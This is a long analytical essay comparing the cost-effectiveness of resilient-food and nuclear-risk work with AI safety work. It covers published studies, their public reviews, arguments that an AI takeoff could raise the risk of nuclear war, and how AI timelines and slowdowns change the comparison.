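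For AI, they needed the risk from *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people can, which would count as transformative AI. They put the AI catastrophe risk *p* at about 5%, a weighted average of two estimates. Two-thirds of the weight went to a 16% total existential risk over the next century multiplied by a 26% share for AI, and one-third went to a direct estimate of 8%. The 16% matches Toby Ord's total, but Ord attributed more than half of his total to AI.

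The published comparison estimates that about 500 people will be working on AI safety when the dangerous systems arrive, and assumes that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each of the 500 extra people would avert 0.006% on average, and under the logarithmic rule the first would avert about 1.4 times the average. Someone who joins now also attracts others, so the field ends up with 2.3 more people instead of one. A career costs $6 million. The model leaves out the extra recruits' salaries, which favours AI safety.

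These averages explain most of the gap between the study and the multiplier of 300. A million dollars of AI safety work removes about 0.003% of the AI risk (*g*). The last million dollars of the food programme removes about 0.08% of the expected loss from nuclear war in the survey version and 0.13% in the expert version (*f*). The foods therefore remove a share of their risk 23 or 39 times as large as AI safety work does. To match AI safety, that share needs to be only about 1.1 or 2.5 times as large, because the study combines a large loss if nuclear war happens with long-lasting benefits and a fairly low AI risk.

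### The ratio and the confidence level

The study gives separate results for the last (100 millionth) dollar of the programme, the average dollar, and the next dollar given in 2022, when total spending on the foods was still under $1 million. Under the same rule, that next dollar is about 100 times as valuable as the last.

| | Survey: ratio to AI safety | Survey: confidence | Expert: ratio to AI safety | Expert: confidence |
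|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
| Average dollar | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Next dollar in 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

The confidence levels for the last and next dollars match those in the abstract of the journal version of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. The preprint gives 86% and 95% for the last dollar in its abstract, and a ratio of 3 in its text but 4 in its table.

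The ratio is the mean value of a dollar spent on foods divided by the mean value of a dollar spent on AI safety. The confidence level is the probability, within the model, that the foods are the better buy. The option with the higher mean value can be the one less likely to do more good. Suppose one grant is certain to do 10 units of good, while another has a 90% chance of doing 1 unit and a 10% chance of doing 200. The first is better with 90% confidence, but the second does about 21 units on average, roughly twice as much.

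In the food study, the expert version has a lower ratio but higher confidence than the survey version, because Sandberg's ranges are narrower. His 95th percentile for the value of a dollar spent on foods is about 30 times his 5th. In the survey version, the 95th percentile is about 1,000 times the 5th, so a small chance of an enormous benefit raises the mean.

Someone who wants to do the most good in expectation should use the ratio. Denkenberger and colleagues considered the confidence levels more robust because a few extreme results can change a mean a lot. That is a good reason to check the extreme results, but a confidence level can't replace the ratio because it doesn't show how much better the better option is.

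Extreme results may be affecting the published ratios. Counting only nuclear war, multiplying the mean inputs together puts the foods ahead by about 20 to 1 in the survey version and 15 to 1 in the expert version. The published ratios are several times lower, possibly because the number of AI safety researchers is drawn from a bell curve that extends below zero. A run that draws only a handful of researchers makes each one look extremely productive, which raises the mean for AI safety. The published ratios are probably reliable only to within about a factor of ten.

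Both measures also assume that the model is correct. The authors say that predicting the far future is so difficult that their real confidence is significantly lower. A summary of the study on the website of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the charity behind most of the work on these foods, leaves this out. It gives a confidence of "at least 84%" and concludes that the foods should be a top priority.

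### Ending the benefits when transformative AI arrives

The authors expected artificial general intelligence to shorten the time the foods would be useful, either by destroying humanity or by providing far better technology for surviving a failed harvest. The expert version hardly reflects this. Sandberg based the useful life of the research on how quickly the world replaces its industrial equipment, with a range of 30 to 150 years. The average benefit therefore lasts until almost 2100, and even the short end of the range runs past 2050. This in effect assumes either that transformative AI is a very long way off or that nuclear winter remains just as dangerous after it arrives.

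The next table is a rough recalculation, not a result from the study. It keeps the study's ranges for useful life but counts no benefits after transformative AI arrives, and it proportionally reduces the published ratios for the last dollar.

| Transformative AI arrives in | Survey: mean years of benefit | Survey: ratio | Expert: mean years of benefit | Expert: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.3 |
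| 15 years | 12 | 3.7 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 50 years | 19 | 5.7 | 47 | 2.5 |
| No limit (as published) | 20 | 6 | 75 | 4 |

On a five-year timeline, the survey version still slightly favours the foods, while the expert version favours AI safety by almost four to one. The survey version changes less because much of the research would be out of date within 20 years anyway. The two options are equal if transformative AI is a little over three years away in the survey version and about 19 years in the expert version.

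Shorter timelines weaken the case for the first dollars much less than the case for the last. On a five-year timeline, the ratio for the next dollar falls from 400 to about 100 in the survey version and from 100 to about 7 in the expert version. Even with a very short timeline, a funder who accepted the other inputs should still have paid for the cheapest steps in 2022, but would have had much less reason to fund the whole programme.

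The confidence levels also fall more slowly than the ratios. If the results are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, like most of the inputs, a five-year timeline lowers confidence that the last dollar spent on the foods does more good than AI safety work to about 70% in the survey version and 60% in the expert version. In the expert version, the foods would then probably do more good than AI safety work, but on average they would do only about a quarter as much.

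Changing only the useful life leaves out several other effects of a short timeline, and it keeps the study's old figures for AI safety.

| What the recalculation leaves out | Which option it favours |
|---|---|
| The authors' chance of war is higher in the next few years than on average over the whole period | Foods, by a factor of up to about 1.4 |
| The foods take time to develop | AI safety (a two-year delay removes two-fifths of the benefit on a five-year timeline) |
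| Nuclear winter might remain a danger after transformative AI arrives | Foods |
| The AI catastrophe risk may be higher than 5% | AI safety, by a factor of about 2 if it is 10% |
| More than 500 people may work on AI safety | Foods, by a factor of 4 if there are 2,000 |
| New researchers have less time to attract others | Foods, by a factor of up to 2.3 |
| Funders pay for five years of work instead of a whole career | AI safety, by a factor of up to 8 |

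The factor of 8 is based on the assumption that the $6 million covers a 40-year career, so five years cost $750,000. The person still contributes until transformative AI arrives.

Some of the AI inputs were already old in 2022. The paper's figure for world spending on AI safety, about $10 million a year, came from a 2017 source, and its example of how general AI had become was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Updating these inputs could change the ranking in either direction. In the expert version with a five-year timeline, assuming 2,000 researchers, no further recruits and an AI risk of 10% would raise the ratio from 0.3 to about 1.3. Counting only five years of salary would then lower it to less than 0.2. It is also unclear whether doubling the work would still avert only 3% of bad outcomes.

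### How much weight the inputs can bear

The survey went to 32 researchers, and only eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the study, and the paper reports that four of the responses came from people affiliated with ALLFED. The simulation drew directly from these eight answers, so one person's opinion set the value of a surveyed input in about an eighth of the runs. The paper acknowledges that people connected with the charity would tend to overestimate both the harm from nuclear war and the benefit of the foods. The survey's wording may also have encouraged overestimates, since it asked how far a war would reduce humanity's potential without suggesting that the answer might be zero.

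The survey's mean loss given war of 42% is the hardest input to accept, because it implies that a full-scale war would do almost half as much lasting damage as extinction. Sandberg's 7% is closer to the middle estimate of 1%, but still well above it. Replacing his figures with that estimate and an annual nuclear hazard of 0.25% lowers the expert version's ratio from 4 to about 0.3, even with benefits that last 75 years. So the loss given war matters about as much to this comparison as whether the timeline is long or very short.

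About half of the benefit in the survey version comes not from full-scale nuclear war but from smaller shocks that suddenly cut world food output by around 10%. A regional nuclear war could cause such a shock, but so could a volcanic eruption, a crop disease or extreme weather on several continents at once. If we count only full-scale nuclear war, the ratio for the last dollar is about 3 instead of 6, and about 0.7 on a five-year timeline. In the expert version, the smaller shocks contribute almost nothing because Sandberg thought they would do very little permanent harm.

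Denkenberger and colleagues tested their conclusion by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. AI safety came out ahead only after they changed three inputs in the survey version or five in the expert version. But they tested the next dollar, for which the initial advantage was 400 or 100 to one. For the last dollar it was only 6 or 4 to one, so much smaller changes would reverse it. The lowest useful life they tried in the expert version was 30 years, so the test didn't cover the shorter timelines that would make the most difference.

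### The public evaluations

This was the first paper evaluated by The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research (David Reinstein, 2023, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*). Three evaluators gave it overall ratings out of 100: Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave 40; Anca Hanea, who works on expert judgement and risk, gave 80; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave 65. Janzwood disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had served on his dissertation committee, and he did not rate the methods.

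Bates thought the study should have compared the foods with doing nothing. When the only result is a ratio to AI safety, the foods can look excellent because the model makes AI safety look poor. He would also have liked evidence that people in AI safety would recognise the figures from the AI half of the model.

In their response, Denkenberger and colleagues cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy's last dollar reduced existential risk at a cost of $200 trillion per world saved. They calculated that the foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective. This doesn't settle Bates's objection, because the mean inputs for AI safety imply a cost of about $600 billion per world saved, which is also more than 300 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. Either the benchmark cost was far too high, or the study overestimates the cost-effectiveness of both kinds of work.

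Bates also found it absurd on its face that about $86 million could prevent around 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. To Bates, the budget seemed to cover inventing the foods but not spreading the knowledge or supplying materials, and the plan seemed to depend on food distribution still working after the war. The authors agreed that their cost was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They also said the budget was only for preparation, which would greatly reduce what people had to spend after a catastrophe. If the programme costs three times as much and achieves the same result, each dollar achieves a third as much on average.

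Another dispute was over the logarithmic rule. Bates argued that if the money pays for an invention, the first dollar achieves nothing and the whole benefit comes when the invention is finished. The authors replied that the programme consists of separate research, planning and pilot projects, and that the cheap early research raises the chance that the rest will succeed. They seem to be right about planning, since a government can act on an unfinished list of foods. Bates's objection is stronger for factory processes, because an unfinished pilot plant produces no food. The very high ratios for the next dollar therefore apply best to plans and communication.

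Bates did not find the agreement between two versions of the model reassuring, because the expert version was in effect a survey of one co-author. The authors said Sandberg had not seen the inputs to the survey version, but accepted that the same early estimates might have influenced everyone in such a small field. Hanea asked whether hidden factors might affect both nuclear war and AI. The authors agreed there were many, but had modelled the two risks as independent to keep the paper manageable.

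Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods because of this study alone. The authors said they had never meant to recommend that. They had chosen AI safety for the comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and they hoped a favourable result would attract new money to resilient foods.

### The study of lost electricity

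The same team had already applied the method to another kind of disaster. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) considered solar storms, cyber attacks, pandemics and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, any of which could shut down power grids. They proposed spending $30 million to $50 million on plans for living without industry. About $5 million of this would pay for a shortwave radio network with 4,000 receivers, enough to put 80% of the world's population within a day's non-motorized travel of a receiver.

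This study also has two versions. The first relies partly on a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, taken after a presentation on the subject. The second uses Sandberg's estimates. Their results differ far more than those of the two versions of the food study. The audience thought the programme would prevent about 40% of the long-term harm from a global loss of industry, while Sandberg thought it would prevent 3%.

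In a version of their comparison posted on a forum, Denkenberger and colleagues reported results from two models. In the first, the last dollar spent on the programme was 20 times as cost-effective as AI safety, with 88% confidence that it was more cost-effective. In Sandberg's model, the last dollar was only 0.05 times as cost-effective, yet the confidence that it was more cost-effective was still about 50%. The average dollar in his model did a fifth as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, yet the confidence that it was more cost-effective was 76%.

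According to the paper, Sandberg's ranges for the programme were much narrower than those for AI safety. In most runs AI safety achieved very little and the programme did slightly better, but in a few runs AI safety achieved so much that its average was five times higher than the programme's. If those few runs are believable, anyone who saw only the 76% figure would fund the wrong project.

Timelines matter less in this study because the benefits last only 25 years on average in the first version and 20 in the second, Sandberg's. If the benefits ended after five years, the ratio for the last dollar would fall from 20 to about 4 in the first version and from 0.05 to about 0.01 in Sandberg's. He chose 20 years as a cautious estimate of how long the radio equipment would last. If he had also used 20 years for the food research, instead of about 75, the last dollar spent on the foods would have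 been worth about the same as a dollar spent on AI safety.

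## When the two risks affect each other

A race to build AI could start a nuclear war, and a nuclear war could change who builds AI and how carefully they do it. The simple model leaves out these effects because it treats nuclear war and AI catastrophe as independent risks. Nuclear weapons could also remain dangerous after transformative AI arrives, and slowing AI down would leave more years in which a war could happen first.

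### AI could make nuclear war more likely

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the risk of nuclear war will rise during an AI takeoff, a period when AI automates research and technology advances much faster. He starts from the political scientist James Fearon's account of why states fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful deal should always leave both better off. Rational governments can still miss that deal because they don't trust each other to keep it, because each side hides its true strength, or because they are fighting over something they can't divide. Cotton-Barratt agrees with Fearon that the last of these rarely causes wars.

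Rapid AI progress makes it harder for rival states to trust each other. Suppose one country is a year away from AI that would give it overwhelming military power. It might sincerely promise never to use that power against its rival, but promises between states hold largely because the states will have to deal with each other again and can punish a breach. The rival won't be able to punish a breach once the leader is far enough ahead, so it may decide that its best chance is to attack now. It would have the same reason to strike before anyone built a weapon that would let the leader destroy its nuclear forces in a surprise attack.

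Faster research also gives governments more secrets to keep and more reasons to fear their rivals. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to pull ahead has the same incentive to attack as one that is right. Leaders will have less time to understand each new technology, and no similar period in history to learn from. A dictator who expects AI to replace the officials and soldiers he depends on has less reason to care that a war would be unpopular.

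This concern also appears in more recent writing. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, an essay from September 2025, notes that some analyses of international relations expect a higher risk of war, including nuclear war, in the years before superintelligence. It opens with a scenario in which a lagging country starts a war out of fear. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom lists major war among the dangers that systems close to human-level AI could bring. He thinks that if death rates change dramatically around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall. All of these claims rest on argument, since nobody has observed an AI takeoff.

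There are also reasons to think deterrence would hold. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,700 warheads, so a surprise attack that destroyed 99% of one side's warheads would still leave it 17 to retaliate with. A leader would have to trust an untested weapon to destroy even more than that. New sensors and interceptors also take time to build, even if AI designs them in a week. A successful first strike is therefore unlikely on a very short timeline, though a frightened government could still attack because it expected one.

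Governments have also started to talk, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). AI might help too, for example by inspecting a rival's weapons without revealing other secrets, or by finding agreements that human negotiators would miss. Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to rise before governments trust such tools enough to use them.

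The extra risk is hard to quantify. Cotton-Barratt writes that, from a distance, AI might seem as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Even that would be alarming, because the average risk would still rise. An annual risk of 0.5% would become either 0.05% or 5%, which average about 2.5%, five times the original. A little over a year at that average would bring a 3% chance of war.

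The next table uses the worked example (*h* = 0.5%, *L* = 10%, *p* = 10%) but adds a fixed 3% chance of war around the time transformative AI arrives. This extra risk applies only if no war has happened earlier, so the chance of war becomes 1 − 0.97(1 − *h*)ᵀ.

| | *T* = 5 | *T* = 15 | *T* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of war, no extra risk | 2.5% | 7.2% | 22.2% |
| Chance of war, 3% extra risk | 5.4% | 10.0% | 24.5% |
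| Break-even multiplier, no extra risk | 45 | 15 | 4.9 |
| Break-even multiplier, 3% extra risk | 20 | 11 | 4.4 |

The extra risk is the same size however long the wait, so it more than doubles the chance of war on the five-year timeline but raises it by only about a tenth on the 50-year one. Short timelines therefore reduce the value of nuclear work by less than they would without the extra risk. The multiplier at five years is now less than five times the multiplier at 50, compared with nine times without the extra risk. With the middle estimates for nuclear war (*h* = 0.25%, *L* = 1%), the extra risk lowers the multiplier from about 890 to 260 on a five-year timeline and from about 300 to 170 on a 15-year one. Both changes favor nuclear work, but it still has to remove a much larger share of its risk than AI safety work does.

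The extra danger also comes at the end of the wait for transformative AI, when slow projects have had time to take effect. For a nuclear project that needs four years to start working, the extra danger lowers the multiplier on a five-year timeline from about 226 to 32.

These improvements assume that the project also works against wars that AI provokes, which many projects wouldn't. A better warning system makes leaders less likely to launch on a false alarm, but it doesn't stop a deliberate attack by a government that thinks it is about to lose everything. The extra danger lowers the value of such a project by about 3%, because a world that it saves from war in year two might still go to war in year five.

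To address this danger more directly, Cotton-Barratt suggests that researchers explain the strategic situation to leaders before a crisis and that governments agree early on how to share the power AI brings. He specifies power rather than wealth because many people and institutions want power for its own sake and might not settle for a share of the profits. A commenter doubted that changing beliefs would achieve much, since campaigns to change minds had very little effect on how the public behaved in the pandemic. Cotton-Barratt replied that preventing a war requires persuading only a few decision-makers, who are probably more open to argument than the public. That is plausible for officials with time to read, but less so for a president in the middle of a crisis.

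A funder could count an agreement about sharing AI's power as either nuclear risk work or AI safety work, but must count the harm from an AI-provoked war only once, in either the nuclear loss *N·L* or the AI catastrophe risk *p*. Cotton-Barratt is unsure whether misaligned AI, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war is the greatest danger from AI. He still thinks the world should pay more attention to misaligned AI, but that attention to the other dangers should grow much more.

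### Nuclear danger may outlast transformative AI

Will Aldred counts nuclear risk only until transformative AI arrives, because he argues that the world will then be a "different ball game". Michael Aird, who ranked nuclear projects with him, replied that this was at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely true. He thought the chance that it was wrong should affect how people choose between causes.

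Aird had explained his doubt in a comment the year before. Many countries, religions and political systems survived the Industrial Revolution. Some people who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before industrialisation also did good that lasted long after it. They could have predicted some of that good, and it didn't depend on changing how industrialisation happened. Knowing where industry would develop first would still have helped them, because they could have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful.

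Today's nuclear work will matter after transformative AI arrives only if nuclear weapons are still a threat and the work still reduces that threat. A treaty might stay in force for decades, or governments with much better AI advisers might replace it with a stronger one within months, leaving the original with little lasting effect.

Suppose a nuclear project started today would reduce the hazard for 50 years if nothing cut its benefits short. The next table shows how the multiplier in the worked example changes with the chance that the project stays useful after transformative AI arrives. The table leaves out the extra 3% risk.

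| Chance the work stays useful | *T* = 5 | *T* = 15 | *T* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| 10% | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| 50% | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Even a 10% chance lowers the five-year multiplier by almost half, because 45 of the project's 50 useful years would come after transformative AI. At 50%, the timeline hardly affects the comparison. But few projects stay useful for 50 years. For a project with only 15 useful years, a 50% chance lowers the five-year multiplier from 45 to 23 and leaves the 15-year multiplier unchanged.

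In their Rethink Priorities essay on short timelines, Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán give several reasons to expect work on problems other than AI to keep some of its value. They consider three arguments for abandoning that work: good AI will solve every other problem, bad AI will make every other problem irrelevant, or AI will change the world so much that we should wait and then plan again.

They respond to the first argument that inventing a solution is only one step. Somebody also has to make it work reliably, pay for it and persuade people to accept it. AI is already good at some kinds of invention, but its effect on politics is much less certain, since both sides of a dispute can use it. This suggests that AI could soon take over much of the research on resilient foods, which is mostly science and engineering. Arms control is less likely to become redundant because it depends on governments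 wanting an agreement. This reverses part of the usual case for food research, which is that its results last longer than diplomatic contacts.

The second argument would also imply that everyone should work on preventing a worldwide nuclear war, since such a war would wipe out the benefits of most other work too. Few people accept that conclusion. The choice should depend on how likely each disaster is and how much a person can do about it. If there is a 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, other work keeps most of its expected value.

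Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán warn that a field that stops work to wait loses its experts, and might have none left when it needs them. Nuclear policy is already at risk of this after the MacArthur Foundation's exit. They also recall that Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism after a huge loss of life, or a world government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of these happened, and traditional diplomacy remained useful. Russell's mistake is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that a thoughtful person can be far too confident that a new technology will change everything.

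The commenter who thought AI could still outweigh other work added that a project that looked good before taking AI into account would rarely look much better afterwards. Someone replied that some would, such as making it harder to buy ingredients for biological weapons. That does little good while most people don't know how to use the ingredients, but much more once AI can teach them. Another commenter thought the same might be true of nuclear risk. In their view, if AI makes nuclear war more likely, nuclear funding should hold steady while AI safety gets more and slow projects on poverty or climate get less.

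Another critic worried that people would ask whether their current work had become useless, when they should ask whether they could achieve more elsewhere. The numbers support this criticism. With the middle estimates for nuclear war and a 15-year timeline, a 50% chance that nuclear work stays useful for 50 years lowers the multiplier from about 300 to 140. Nuclear work then keeps all of its value from before AI arrives and gains more afterwards, but to match AI work, a unit of effort still has to remove 140 times as large a share of nuclear risk as it would of AI risk. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán have a good case against writing off whole fields, but they didn't try to show that nuclear work is the better choice at the margin.

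### What a war would do to AI development

A nuclear war that civilisation survived would probably delay AI. In an online discussion in 2010, one participant suspected, unhappily, that such a war would lower existential risk overall, because people would have more time to think about the dangers while they rebuilt society. They added that trying to start one for this reason was not a winning strategy.

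Some people who replied doubted that the survivors could rebuild. The first industrial societies had plentiful coal and later oil, and people have already used up many of the deposits that were easiest to reach. Someone answered that an enormous amount of coal remained, but nobody in the discussion knew how much of it people could reach without modern machinery. One participant would say only that recovery was more likely than not.

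Another respondent accepted that more time would be useful, but judged that people would lose more from thinking less clearly after a war than they would gain from the extra years. The respondent stressed that new information could easily change that conclusion. Extra time to think about AI might also be worth little before anyone has a credible research programme, a problem much like the one Toby Ord calls nearsightedness.

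Researchers now have advanced AI systems to study, so losing them would be a larger part of the harm from a nuclear war. After a war, researchers might have decades to think but no working data centres to test their ideas. They would be in roughly the same position as in 2010, planning for machines they couldn't examine.

Whether a delay helps depends on how much safety research people complete before transformative AI arrives, rather than on the number of years. Suppose AI is 15 years away and a war breaks out in year five, delaying AI by ten years. Researchers would then have 20 years left instead of ten. At half their previous pace, they would complete as much research as they would have without the war. At a quarter of the pace, they would complete only five years' worth. If each normal year of research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guesses in *How Do AI Timelines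 Affect Existential Risk?*, AI risk would then be five points higher than without the war.

A nuclear war could easily slow safety research more than AI development. Cotton-Barratt doubts that it would kill nearly everyone or destroy most technological knowledge, so the surviving powers would still know roughly how to build advanced AI. They would also fear each other more, which would give them more reason to rush and make them less willing to consider a pause. McAleese adds that even without a war, worsening relations between major powers could make it harder for countries and AI laboratories to cooperate on safety.

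A war might also change the values of the people who eventually build AI. The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead expect values to be worse after a global catastrophe. MacAskill thinks the survivors would be less cooperative, less trusting and less open-minded about ethics. Beckstead worries about a catastrophe that hits open societies hardest and leaves authoritarian ones relatively stronger.

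*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* challenges their confidence, arguing that democracies would probably survive in disproportionate numbers and that, even after a complete collapse, some new societies would probably become democratic. In a list of 74 major civilisations, democracy seems to have arisen independently in about four: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala in Mexico. This evidence is weak because an AI model compiled and scored the list, and a person quickly checked only the borderline cases. The essay still predicts that the world after a collapse would be somewhat less democratic than today's, because today's is unusually democratic.

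A nuclear war might worsen people's values for only a few generations, but if advanced AI arrived in that time, those values could shape it and become permanent, as the essay also mentions. A war is therefore more dangerous when the survivors can build transformative AI within a decade or two than when they need a century. It may be most harmful shortly before AI would have arrived, since the survivors would have most of the technology and little time to repair their politics.

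The model can include these effects by using a different probability of AI catastrophe after a war. With the middle estimates and a 15-year timeline, the multiplier is about 300. If a war raised *p* from 10% to 15%, as in the example of research at a quarter of its normal pace, the war would destroy about 6.5% of the future's expected value instead of 1%, and the multiplier for preventing war would fall to about 47. If the war instead lowered *p* to 9%, the reduction in AI risk would almost cancel the 1% loss. Preventing the war would then do almost nothing for the long-term future, though it would still save an enormous number of lives.

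When the loss given war is small, a change of one or two percentage points in AI risk can therefore matter more than all of a war's other effects. Most of the specific arguments suggest that AI risk would rise, which favours nuclear work. But delay could be beneficial, so the average increase is probably smaller than in the worst scenarios. If *L* already includes the indirect harm that Carl Shulman described in the discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, *p* should stay unchanged.

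This argument supports resilience work less strongly than it supports prevention. Feeding people after a war could keep governments and universities running, but it wouldn't restore trust between countries that had just destroyed each other's cities, or rebuild the chip factories.

### Slowing AI leaves more time for a war

Slowing AI development would also give people more time for AI safety work. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if people used the time to work on alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

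A nuclear war could also happen during any extra year before transformative AI. With *h* at 0.5%, Amodei's year or two would add about 0.5 to 1 percentage point to the chance of war before transformative AI. With the worked example's loss given war, the expected loss from that added risk is only about a twentieth of the gain McAleese expects from the extra research.

McAleese's very low estimate of the risk added by a year's delay to AI covers only state risks, and new technologies other than AI could be far more dangerous. Using Toby Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other new or unforeseen threats, McAleese puts their total risk at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. That is about 0.08 percentage points a year if the risk is spread evenly. A year of alignment research would still remove more than ten times as much risk as the delay added, but the advantage would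 shrink as researchers ran out of easy problems or the other technologies came closer. McAleese concludes that a delay of hundreds of years would probably be a mistake, though it might be reasonable if nuclear war and natural disasters were the only other risks.

Bostrom's paper argues for less delay because it counts only people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%.

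Waiting can still be worthwhile in Bostrom's models if safety work progresses fast enough. If AI would start with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work lowered that risk by a tenth each year, the best delay would be about eight months. If the risk started at 50%, the best delay would be more than nine years. He adds many complications, including tests that show how safe a system is, and often recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully. Researchers would learn fastest during that pause because they could study the actual system.

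In this framework, nuclear war accounts for only a small part of the harm from waiting. Bostrom's figure of 40 years implies that about 2.5% of people die each year. If a war has a 0.5% annual chance and would kill half of humanity, it adds 0.25 percentage points, a tenth of that rate. If the annual chance rose to 5%, the high figure in Cotton-Barratt's example, during an AI takeoff, war would double the death rate. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, doubling the death rate after the capability exists shortens the best pause from about 16 months to under seven.

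These waiting times don't apply directly to someone who wants to protect the long-term future, and Bostrom deliberately leaves that analysis for later work. From that point of view, there is much less reason to hurry, because deaths from old age don't reduce the chance that humanity survives. But a dangerous period just before AI arrives would make long pauses less attractive on either view.

Slowing AI can add much more time than preventing nuclear war when the timeline is short. In the worked example, ending all nuclear risk would add about 18 days of expected peace on a five-year timeline and half a year on a 15-year one. A campaign with a one in 20 chance of slowing AI by a year would therefore add as much time on the five-year timeline, but it would need about a one in two chance on the 15-year timeline. On the 50-year timeline, ending nuclear risk would add 5.7 years, more than even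 a certain one-year slowdown.

Slowing AI would also add time when it is probably most useful, since researchers would spend it on the most advanced systems. Preventing a war also preserves earlier years, when systems are less advanced. But slowing AI does not protect the future from a war, and that protection accounts for most of the value of nuclear work on short timelines.

Slowing AI and preventing war also make each other more valuable. The time a slowdown gains is useful only if no war interrupts it, and nuclear work protects more years when AI arrives later. Extending the worked example from five years to seven raises the chance of war from 2.5% to 3.4% and lowers the multiplier from 45 to 32. If research in the two extra years also lowers the AI catastrophe risk from 10% to 8%, the multiplier falls to 25. A nuclear project that takes four years to take effect benefits even more, because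 it now has three years to reduce the risk instead of one. McAleese similarly argues that reducing other existential risks would make it safer to delay AI if researchers needed more time.

A slowdown could also change the annual nuclear hazard. Cotton-Barratt thinks anything that persistently slowed AI would help, though he finds it hard to identify actions that would do so. He is more wary of a temporary pause. If companies or governments store up improvements in secret during the pause, progress afterwards could be faster and more destabilising than if nobody had paused. But a well-timed pause could help if leaders used it to reach a shared understanding of the situation.

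Bostrom lists other ways a pause could make war more likely. Calls for a pause might convince governments that AI matters more to their security than they had thought. Countries might sign an agreement and then accuse each other of cheating. A recession caused by the pause could make people see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

A slowdown's effect on the extra risk around AI's arrival could easily outweigh the risk from a year or two more of ordinary exposure. With a five-year timeline and a 3% extra risk, the total chance of nuclear war is 5.4%. If a two-year slowdown lowers the extra risk to 2%, the total is still 5.4%, despite the added time. If the slowdown ends in a scramble that raises the extra risk to 6%, the total is 9.2%.

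Parts of Amodei's proposals could push in either direction. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes laws that would require outside evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wants to make sure that authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States. These restrictions may be necessary to persuade American companies and politicians to slow down at all. But they would leave China facing a rival that intends to stay ahead, and Cotton-Barratt fears that a lagging power might attack in that situation.

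An agreement to slow down together would reduce that fear more, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. Amodei proposes starting with outside evaluators, who would get the same access to AI companies as employees have, and he recognises that checking compliance by authoritarian governments will be much harder. Nuclear specialists have decades of experience with inspections between hostile governments, so some of them could help give AI safety work more time by working on how to verify limits on AI, even if transformative AI is too close for another nuclear treaty to do much good.

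## Averaging over timelines and dividing effort

Each comparison so far has assumed a single arrival date. Funders don't know the date, so their choice should reflect all the plausible dates and how likely each one is.

### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of AI's arrival differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, known for its AI 2027 scenario, uses several milestones. An *Automated Coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it much closer to transformative AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028,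 and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The group's August forecast combined three methods. One extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the part of this factor above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The other two methods extrapolate the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging, though the same few people chose the inputs to all of them. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was too confident.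 He put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

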